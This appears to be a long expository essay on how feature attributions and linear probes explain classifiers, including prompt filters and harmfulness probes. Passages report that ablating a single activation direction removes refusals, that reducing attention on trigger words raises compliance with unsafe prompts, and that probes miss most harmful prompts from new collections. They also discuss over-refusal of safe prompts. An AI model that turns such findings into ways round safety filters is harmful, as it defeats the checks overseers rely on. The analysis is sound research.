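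It is unclear whether using the path is worth the extra computation. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compared a 20-point version with a simpler method that multiplies each input by its gradient once. They blanked out the tokens each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the correct next word dropped. Across six language models and two datasets, the simpler method did as well or better in nine of 12 comparisons. These models were predicting words rather than danger, so the result may not carry over to guards.

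### The reference changes the numbers

The empty prompt is a common reference but an odd one, because few people wonder why a question about Python scored differently from an empty prompt. They are more likely to wonder why it scored differently from "How do I start a Python process?", which also scores 0.1. Both questions contain "process", so with that reference "process" gets a Shapley value of 0 and "kill" gets +0.1. Integrated gradients give the same values.

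| Method and reference | "kill" | "process" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Shapley, from the empty prompt | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Shapley, from "How do I start a Python process?" | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Shapley, from "How do I kill a person?" | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Shapley, averaged over a programming forum | +0.16 | −0.06 | +0.1 |

The last row averages the attributions over a hypothetical collection of harmless forum prompts, none with "kill" and 80% with a computing word. SHAP software often uses a background collection like this. The row is a weighted average of two other rows, and prompts from a different forum would give different numbers.

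Each row makes a different comparison, so "process" can correctly come out as the most important word in the prompt in one row and as irrelevant in another. The leave-one-out numbers even mix two comparisons, since the number for "kill" comes from comparison with a prompt that keeps "process", and the number for "process" comes from comparison with a prompt that keeps "kill".

Even for a linear classifier with fixed weights, such as one that counts words, a feature's Shapley value depends on whose prompts are used to compute the average. Lundberg and Lee show that if the features are independent, the Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average.

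Attributions also depend on the scale. On log-odds, leave-one-out gives "kill" +0.81 and "process" −2.77. An attribution should therefore come with the method, the reference or background data, the scale and, for LIME, the width. Without these, "the word 'process' contributed −0.3" has no definite meaning. There is no general rule for choosing the reference, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* calls the choice an open research question. For a blocked prompt, a sensible reference is probably a similar prompt that the filter allowed, since that is the contrast the user cares about.

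### Inputs that nobody would type

Deleting "kill" from the prompt leaves "How do I a Python process?" The broken grammar doesn't affect the toy classifier's score, but a language model is trained on mostly fluent text, so its score may reflect the broken grammar as well as the missing word. The attribution then mixes the two effects. LIME and SHAP make this worse by deleting many words at once. Replacing words with padding tokens or zero vectors doesn't solve the problem, because the model was seldom or never trained on questions with these in the middle.

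Replacing "kill" with "start" avoids the problem and gives an attribution of +0.1 in the toy example. But this number measures the effect of "kill" relative to "start", and using "stop" as the replacement might have given a different number.

The integrated gradients method adds up gradients at points that represent no word, such as the vector halfway between a blank and "kill". Suppose someone rewrote the toy formula as 0.1 + 0.7K − 0.6K²P. Since K is always 0 or 1 in a real prompt, K² equals K and every real prompt keeps its score. But on the path K takes values such as 0.5, and integrated gradients now give +0.3 and −0.2 instead of +0.4 and −0.3. The Shapley values stay the same because they use only the four real inputs. So two classifiers that give every real prompt the same score can get different integrated gradients. This is consistent with the rule about identical networks, which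 covers only networks that agree on every possible input, including inputs that correspond to no text. Liu and colleagues mention a later variant by Sanyal and Ren that adapts the path to the discrete embeddings of real words.

Tabular data has the same problem. SHAP software commonly replaces a feature it treats as absent with values from other cases, as if features were independent. For a crash predictor, this can create a case that combines midnight with broad daylight. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using averages that account for how features occur together. Those averages are harder to compute, and Lundberg and Lee treat independence as an optional simplification.

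### Group names in hate-speech classifiers

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) used attribution to study classifiers that flagged harmless text because it mentioned a group of people. They trained a word-counting model and BERT, an early text encoder, on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They collected 25 group names, including "muslim" and "black", from the words with the highest weights in the word-counting model.

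BERT has no such weights, so they used a relative of leave-one-out called sampling and occlusion:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus p)\big]$$

Here s is the classifier's raw score for hate minus its raw score for non-hate, and x∖p is the text with phrase p replaced by padding. A language model rewrites the words around p, and the average over these versions measures what p adds across many contexts. If one toy context in ten contained a computing word, "kill" would get an average of 0.64, even though it adds only 0.1 in the prompt about Python. "Jews", "islam" and "muslim" were among the 20 words with the highest averages on the Gab test posts.

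Kennedy and colleagues then checked whether this reliance caused errors. They collected 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the group names and assumed that none was hate speech, quotations aside. BERT flagged 22% of them. They also intervened in two ways, by deleting the group names from all training and test posts and by adding a penalty during training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w)^2$$

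where the sum runs over the group names in a post and α sets the strength. The penalty pushes the attribution of the names towards zero but leaves them in the text. In one version of it, φ came from plain occlusion, without the rewritten contexts.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments, largely with the original code. The table shows results for classifiers trained on Gab, with α set to 0.1 for both penalties.

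| Training | F1, original | News flagged, original | F1, rerun | News flagged, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.68 | 22% | 0.60 | 30% |
| Group names deleted | 0.63 | 10% | 0.58 | 16% |
| Penalty, plain occlusion | 0.64 | 11% | 0.56 | 10% |
| Penalty, sampling and occlusion | 0.70 | 17% | 0.64 | 25% |

Deleting the names roughly halved the false alarms in both studies, which is good evidence that classifiers trained this way rely on the names. This evidence applies more to the training recipe than to the particular classifier Kennedy and colleagues explained, because each row reports results for a newly trained classifier. Deletion also reduced accuracy on real hate speech to some extent, as expected when the target of an insult disappears from the text.

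The evidence for the repair seems weaker than the evidence for the diagnosis. In the rerun, the sampling penalty lowered false alarms from 30% to 25%, but individual runs varied by about 5 points. For classifiers trained on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, Kennedy and colleagues reported that a stronger penalty lowered false alarms from 8% to 5%, but in the rerun they rose from 8% to 9%. Purohit and colleagues still list the Stormfront improvement among the claims they reproduced, so their table is more reliable than their summary.

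The penalty also made the classifier rely more on other words. Kennedy and colleagues point to "poisoned" and "blamed" as hate-related words that became more important. But "stayed", "alive" and "ought" also entered the top 20, which is hard to see as a better understanding of hate speech.

### Words that trigger refusals

Chatbots trained to refuse dangerous requests make similar mistakes. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts and marked the words in each that seemed likely to cause a refusal. They then ran three attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and counted how often the tokens each method highlighted matched the marked words. SHAP scored 0.82, integrated gradients 0.76 and ablation (another name for leave-one-out) 0.71.

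This ranking measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the marks record what people expected to trigger a refusal. If the model refused because of an unexpected word, a method that correctly found that word would lose points.

Yuan and colleagues then intervened on the words that SHAP had flagged. They told the model to ignore those words, had a language model rephrase the prompt to avoid them, or reduced the attention that the model paid to them. All three treatments made all four Llama models they tested answer more safe prompts. Rephrasing raised the share that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 91.6% to 98.7%. The treatments also made the models answer more unsafe prompts. Reducing attention raised the share of unsafe prompts that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answered from 28.5% to 44.0%.

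This gives some support to the attributions, though less than it seems. Rephrasing changes much more than the flagged words. The instruction to ignore a word is the most targeted of the treatments that leave the prompt's wording alone, and on Llama-3.1-8B it gained only 1.4 percentage points on safe prompts, or about five prompts. Yuan and colleagues also don't report trying the same treatments on randomly chosen words. Without that comparison, it's hard to say how much of the gain came from SHAP finding the right words and how much came from changing the prompt at all.

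Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, used integrated gradients to choose tokens for new test prompts. For each of 25 language models, they trained a small encoder to imitate which prompts the model refused, and computed attributions on the encoder. This saves money and works for closed models such as GPT-4o-mini, whose gradients are unavailable. They divided each attribution by the token's frequency in English, so rare words can rank above words with a larger effect. Another language model then wrote harmless prompts around the top three tokens.

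An attribution computed on an imitator describes the imitator, not the real model. Pu and colleagues partly made up for this by sending the finished prompts to the real models and counting refusals. That shows whether the prompts provoke refusals, which was their main purpose, but not whether the chosen tokens were responsible. A harmless prompt about sneaking into a surprise party differs from other prompts in more than the word "sneak". Comparing it with a matched prompt without that word would have tested the word's effect directly.

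### Darkness and weather in a crash predictor

*Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a forest of decision trees on 64 features to distinguish crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists from safe driving. The paper explained the model with TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute Shapley values for tree-based models. Poor lighting (0.159), adverse weather (0.115) and night (0.072) had the largest mean absolute Shapley values over 1,000 predictions.

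They checked the ranking by removing groups of features and retraining. Removing the four lighting features caused the largest drop in AUC of any single group, from 0.833 to 0.770, followed by the weather and other environmental features. The correlation between the SHAP values and the drops in AUC was 0.94. Retraining shows how well a new model can do without some features, which differs a little from how much the existing model uses them, but the agreement is reassuring about the ranking as a description of the classifier.

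The agreement between SHAP and retraining is much weaker evidence about roads than about the classifier. The crash records contained no safe driving, so Roy and colleagues made their safe examples by editing crashes. They switched 80% of them to better lighting, 70% to daytime, 90% to good weather and 85% to dry roads. A classifier trained to tell the originals from the edited copies will rely on lighting and weather, since the editing changed them. Even perfect agreement between SHAP and retraining could therefore mostly reflect how the training data were made. Roy and colleagues list the artificial examples as a limitation, but they also recommend better street lighting partly because of these results.

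The importance of rush hour also depended on which other features were included. Its SHAP value was only 0.004 among the 64 features, where the hour of the day carries much of the same information, but it ranked first in a reduced set without the correlated features.

The SHAP values also don't explain the safety score that a driver would see. Roy and colleagues computed them on a forest of 200 trees trained for the analysis, while the production model has 100. The production system then applies hand-set penalties to the model's score, including a 25% cut for unlit darkness. Changing a scenario from daylight to unlit darkness lowers the final score by about 29 points out of 100. This tests the whole system, but part of the drop comes from the penalty. Checking the attribution would require making the same change on the forest alone.

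## When do attributions mislead?

People usually read an attribution to learn what would happen if something changed, such as whether a robot would be safer at a lower speed. Even a correctly computed attribution may not answer that. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that attributions from SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most popular methods, can be no better than guessing at answering such questions.

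### Rising or falling risk

The problem arises even with one feature. Suppose a collision predictor uses only a robot's speed. The robot is moving at 2 metres per second, the predicted risk is 0.8, and the reference input is a stationary robot. Training might have produced any of these four predictors.

| How risk changes with speed | Risk at 0 m/s | Risk at 1.8 m/s | Risk at 2 m/s | Attribution of speed |
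|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.8 | +0.7 |
| Rises to 0.9 at 1 m/s, then slowly falls | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.8 | +0.7 |
| Rises to 0.8 at 1 m/s, then stays flat | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.8 | +0.7 |
| Falls to 0.45 at 1 m/s, then rises | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.8 | 0 |

With a single feature, SHAP and integrated gradients both return the predicted risk at the input minus the predicted risk at the reference. If speed is that feature and the two risks are 0.8 and 0.1, speed gets +0.7 regardless of how a small change in speed would affect the prediction. Slowing down slightly lowers the predicted risk if the curve of risk against speed is rising at the input, raises it if the curve is falling, and leaves it unchanged if the curve is flat. A predictor could learn a curve that falls at high speeds if it was trained on records of robots that drive fast mostly in empty aisles.

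An attribution of zero can mislead too. In the bottom row, speed gets an attribution of zero, although slowing down lowers the risk by the same amount as in the top row. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a 2021 analysis of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result.

### What the theorem covers

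The theorem applies to any attribution method with two properties. A method is *complete* if the attributions for an input always add up to the difference between its score and the average score of the reference inputs:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

Here μ is the distribution of reference inputs, which may be a single input or a whole training set. With a single reference input, this is the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

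A method is *linear* if it handles a sum of separate curves one curve at a time. If the classifier has the form f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), each feature must get the attribution it would get if its own curve were the whole classifier. Together, the two properties leave no freedom for such a sum:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f_j(X_j)$$

A classifier with a thousand features can therefore have the problem in the table for every one of them. SHAP has both properties, and so do integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions. The plain gradient, LIME and leave-one-out are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them.

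There are also two conditions on the setting. First, the feature must be able to vary in both directions from its current value, and some reference values must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the set of classifiers that training could have produced must be rich enough that, whatever the score does near the input, the set includes classifiers that do the same thing there and follow simple piecewise linear functions everywhere else. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition.

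Now suppose a user has to decide, from the attributions alone, whether risk rises or falls with speed near the input. Let specificity be the probability that the user recognises a rising classifier, and sensitivity the probability that the user recognises a falling one, each measured on the classifier where the user does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any way of reading the attributions,

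$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip gets 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "rising" gets 1 and 0. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a total above 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether the score responds to a feature at all, which is what someone looking for a shortcut wants to know.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by constructing classifiers whose attributions mislead. They choose any behaviour near the input and any number for the attribution. They keep that behaviour fixed and attach a straight line just outside the neighbourhood. Changing the line's slope changes the average score of the reference inputs, and therefore the attribution, so they adjust the slope until the attribution equals the chosen number. They can get the same number for a curve that rises near the input and one that falls, so a user can't tell from the attribution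 which curve the classifier follows.

This is a statement about the worst case, and ordinary training might seldom produce such pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For curves of the form ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve at x = 1 more than a quarter of the time. (Their calculation needs the reference inputs to average zero and have a mean square between 0.5 and 1, although the formal statement omits the first requirement.)

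They ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten small networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the score changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know the effect of one pixel. The tabular results are probably more relevant to a collision predictor.

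### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to state the question precisely and then run the classifier on changed inputs. Suppose the question is whether a feature has any effect within a range of width δ, and only effects of size ε or more matter. If the score cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, then n random queries never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real effect with probability

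$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect an effect 92% of the time. Testing ten features jointly under the same settings takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The remedy therefore takes far fewer queries when someone is testing a specific suspicion than when they are searching for any effect at all.

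Despite the theorem, SHAP and integrated gradients still describe a linear model correctly, and they still show how the difference in score from the reference divides among the features. The plain gradient reliably predicts the effect of a small enough change, although how small depends on the classifier. Knowing more about the classifier also helps. If a developer builds a collision predictor so that predicted risk can never fall as speed rises, a user can be sure that slowing down won't raise the predicted risk. An attribution of +0.7 for speed would still not show whether slowing down a little lowers it.

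Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, set a different standard, which even the gradient fails. They start with every function the classifier might be and keep only those that give the same score as the classifier for the input. They then discard any that would produce a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the set less complex, which roughly means that its functions are less able to fit random noise.

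By this standard, the gradient is uninformative about a function if we know only that the function is differentiable, because functions with the same slope at one point can differ in almost any way elsewhere. It becomes informative if we also know that the function has small slopes and little curvature. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about trees known to be shallow. A developer can also make an explanation more useful by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

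Because of this, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that attributions in their current form would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The interpretation of that law is still in dispute, and their mathematics deals with tabular data. But for any classifier, an attribution seems more useful when it comes with facts about how smooth or simple the classifier is.

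### Important features that don't predict danger

A feature can also get a large attribution without being related to danger by itself. Suppose a robot's distance sensor drifts with temperature, so that its reading is the true distance plus a temperature-dependent error. A good collision predictor will use a thermometer to subtract the error. The thermometer reading alone may be useless for predicting collisions, but it has a weight in the predictor, so it gets a nonzero attribution whenever the temperature differs from the reference.

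Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists proofs that SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give importance to suppressors, as does the gradient. These methods are correct that the classifier uses temperature, but it would be a mistake to infer that temperature predicts collisions on its own. An engineer who made that mistake might remove the thermometer and make the predictor worse.

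### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

One of the main reasons to explain a classifier is to find shortcuts its developers haven't thought of. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations are useful for this, using shortcuts they had planted.

They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of dogs labelled by breed. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital tag to images in the pre-puberty class, so that a network could recognise the class by the tag. Their other artifacts were a striped pattern and a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the artifact to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that went with it. They considered a network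 to rely on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and to be clean if it happened less than 10% of the time for every artifact and class.

The tests covered four attribution methods, including integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network. They also covered TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example images, and influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on the error for a given input.

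For the attribution methods, they compared heat maps using an index of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table gives results for the hand X-rays. IG stands for integrated gradients and GBP for Guided Backprop.

| Maps compared | Desired value | Tag, IG | Tag, GBP | Blur, IG | Blur, GBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
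| Shortcut network on an image with the artifact, and an ideal map that marks only the artifact | High | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Shortcut network and clean network, both on images without the artifact | Low | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Shortcut network and clean network, both on images with the artifact | Low | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag when it was in the image, so someone who already suspects hospital tags can use the maps to check. They largely missed the blur, even on blurred images.

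The comparison on images without the artifact represents an engineer who suspects nothing and is looking at ordinary X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer. The integrated gradients result doesn't quite support that, because a similarity of 0.35 is weak and means the two networks' maps did differ. But maps also differ between networks that were never given a shortcut. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps from models trained with different random seeds. Adebayo and colleagues' tables don't compare two clean networks, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the shortcut. Their conclusion still seems right in practice, since the engineer has only one network and doesn't know what a clean one's maps would look like.

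Attribution maps often highlighted the tag even for clean networks, whose predicted class rarely switches when the tag appears. On tagged images, these networks' maps had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to the ideal map that marks only the tag, depending on the task and method. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. Some of this highlighting may still be accurate, because the tag could change a clean network's score without switching its predicted class.

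TCAV raised fewer false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the shortcuts themselves, it detected the tag and the stripe but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish the shortcut networks from the clean ones. Influence functions revealed a shortcut only when the chosen test image contained it.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The table gives the median ratings.

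| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the shortcut model, which is fair if a rating of 3 does not count as rejection. But people who used SmoothGrad or TCAV without a warning still rated the shortcut model one point below the clean one, while people without explanations rated the two models the same. The explanations may have made people slightly suspicious of the shortcut model without giving them enough reason to reject it.

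### A classifier in place of the human reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by training a classifier to tell from an explanation whether a network relied on a planted artifact. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks in each group and tested it on explanations from the other 60 networks. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

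The artifacts were a small square, a stripe and random noise, and the images were synthetic pictures of simple shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes.

| Explanation | Accuracy on dSprites | Accuracy on 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps from integrated gradients | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.72 |

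Most surprisingly, the classifier was at least 98% accurate on 3dshapes images that lacked the artifact and came from a class unrelated to it, even though a human reader would see no obvious sign of a shortcut in their heat maps. On the same kind of image in dSprites, it was only 59% to 69% accurate.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people could notice a shortcut they didn't know about, and Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained any trace of one. Explanations can contain a trace that nobody is able to see. Cardozo and colleagues' classifier also had a large advantage because it learned from 140 networks labelled for the artifact it had to detect. An engineer who has one network and doesn't suspect a particular shortcut has no such examples. Someone who does suspect one could train example networks, but it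 would usually be easier to add the suspected feature to some inputs and see whether the score changes.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures. When they replaced the heat maps with pure noise, the measure for known shortcuts was 0.965, barely below the 1.000 for ideal maps. Their own score fell from 0.82 to 0.51, correctly showing that the noise was useless. But this criticism may not fully apply to the original experiments, because Adebayo and colleagues found that two random images had near-zero similarity. The two groups probably scaled their maps differently.

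### From images to text

These experiments on planted shortcuts all used images, so their numbers should not be applied to a prompt filter. Adebayo and colleagues mention a similar 2021 experiment on text classifiers, in which Bastings and colleagues found that how well an attribution method works depends on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. A method's success on one filter is therefore limited evidence that it will work on another, which is a good reason to run a planted-feature test on the filter being explained.

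The contrast between the tag and the blur probably carries over to prompts. A heat map can highlight a giveaway word, as it can the tag, but length and tone are more like the blur because they belong to the whole prompt. Suppose a classifier starts at 0.1 and adds 0.01 for every word. It gives a 50-word prompt a score of 0.6, and SHAP correctly gives each word +0.01. The heat map is faint and even, and nothing in it points to length, which accounts for five-sixths of the score. A reader would have to suspect length and then test it, for instance by padding the prompt with harmless text.

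The impossibility theorem assumes features on a continuous scale, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same argument to work for discrete features with more than a few values. A word that can only be present or absent has too few values, but a position in a prompt can hold thousands of different words, so the same problem arises when someone asks how replacing a word would change the score. Suppose a prompt scores 0.8 with "kill" and 0.1 with a blank in its place. Measured from the blanked prompt, "kill" gets +0.7 whether the classifier would give 0.1 or 0.9 to the same prompt with "murder". Anyone who wants to know how easily an attacker could avoid the filter by changing a word has to test the replacements.

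### Maps that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had already questioned heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, erasing what it learned should change the map. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after.

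Plain gradients changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized, but Guided Backprop and a related method, Guided GradCAM, showed almost no change even when every weight was random. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no training. This may be why Guided Backprop was both the best method at marking a known tag in the 2022 experiments and the most prone to false alarms, since a tag has sharp edges whether or not the network relies on it.

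Integrated gradients were harder to judge. In one example, a bird remained visible in the map after the weights in several blocks of the network had been randomized. The method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the reference, so the shape of the input can appear in the map whatever the network does. But the signs of the attributions changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original map, calculated with the signs included, fell to zero. People who look only at which regions are bright would miss this change.

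In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training data but did no better than chance on new images. Even so, an analyst could have mistaken the networks' integrated gradients maps for legitimate explanations.

Later papers have made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the data. In its experiments on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted that object and passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that integrated gradients pass if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, and argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. Failure is therefore a reason to examine a method more closely, but it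 doesn't prove the method is useless. Passing proves even less, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass easily.

### When methods disagree

Practitioners often run more than one explanation method and get different answers. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), where they compared six methods on eight models and four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners they interviewed, 84% had encountered the problem in their daily work, and there seemed to be no principled way to resolve it.

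Attribution methods can disagree because they make different comparisons, as they did for the prompt about killing a Python process. This kind of disagreement is harmless, because the user can pick the comparison that matters.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This might reduce confusion for practitioners, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation answers the right question. SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly on all four collision predictors above, and neither shows whether the robot should slow down. More generally, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so agreement between two such methods adds little evidence. It is more useful to compare an attribution with the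 result of a controlled edit.

Agreement also doesn't protect against a dishonest developer. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can build a classifier so that LIME and SHAP report harmless features instead of the ones it relies on. Reassuring results from these methods therefore don't prove that a classifier ignores a forbidden feature. Auditing the explanations afterwards may be hard too, as Günther and colleagues point out, citing work by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg.

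## What does a probe on a model's activations respond to?

A probe's name, such as "harmfulness probe" or "lie detector", describes only what its developer wanted to detect, but people tend to read it as an explanation of the score. Some probes that flag nearly every harmful prompt from one collection flag almost none from another, which suggests that they are not detecting harmfulness.

### Training a probe

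To train a linear probe, a developer runs a language model on labelled examples and saves an activation vector h from each one, often at the last token, where the model has processed the whole prompt. The language model itself doesn't change. Training then looks for a weight vector w and a constant b that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

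where y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The result is a direction in the space of activations, and the further a prompt's vector lies along it, the higher the score. Sparse autoencoders try to break activations into many units with readable meanings, but a probe offers a single direction, and a person supplies its name.

A direction that fits the training data is easy to find. The activation vectors of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, have 2,560 coordinates. With 800 training prompts, some direction will almost always perfectly separate the prompts labeled harmful from those labeled harmless, even if the labels were random. High accuracy on held-out prompts is better evidence, but it shows only that the two groups differ in some consistent way.

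Suppose two coordinates of a model's activations have clear meanings. H is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Q is 3 if the prompt is a question and 0 if it is a command. In the training data, every harmful prompt is a question and every harmless one is a command. The penalty favours small weights, and a given weight changes the log-odds more on Q than on H because Q varies more. Training might therefore produce a probe with log-odds of H + 3Q − 5.

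| Prompt | H | Q | Log-odds | Verdict | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless command | 0 | 0 | −5 | Harmless | Yes |
| Harmful question | 1 | 3 | +5 | Harmful | Yes |
| Harmless question | 0 | 3 | +4 | Harmful | No |
| Harmful command | 1 | 0 | −4 | Harmless | No |

This probe correctly classifies every prompt like those in its training data and misclassifies all others, even though the activations contain a perfect indicator of harm. If the developer adds harmless questions and harmful commands in equal numbers and retrains the probe, the weight on Q falls to zero.

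The probe also doesn't show what the language model does with this information. The model may not use the mixture H + 3Q in any later computation. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that probes may pick up statistical regularities that the model never uses, and that the direction that best predicts a behaviour can differ from the one that best controls it. Finding out whether a model uses a direction requires changing the activations and observing its behaviour. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from the activations of several open models. The models stopped refusing harmful prompts, while their scores on general tests stayed close to normal.

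Anyone who cites a probe to explain why a model did something needs this kind of evidence. It isn't necessary for using a probe as a filter, because the probe can detect danger well even if it responds to information the model doesn't use.

### From one collection to another

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on seven open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a close relative of logistic regression, trained on the last layer's activations at the last token. Each training set combined one public collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts, using at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy was consistently above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

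They then tested some of the probes on collections not used in training. These probes had been trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and harmful prompts from either ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTailsEval. The new collections were Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. The table gives two of the worst results and two of the best, in per cent.

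| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy, same collections | Dolly prompts let through | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

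A threshold set too high for the new prompts can't fully explain the misses, because the Llama 3.1 70B probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts and only 0.4% of the harmful AdvBench prompts. A more likely reason is the one in the toy example. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of commands, so a probe could separate them by grammatical form. AdvBench's harmful prompts are also commands, so such a probe would classify them as harmless. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they do test whether phrasing matters.

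### Vocabulary and phrasing

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers that only count words and short word sequences. These classifiers score a prompt by how often its words occurred in harmful and in harmless training prompts. They were 84% to 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, and usually above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt, were also 94% to 98% accurate.

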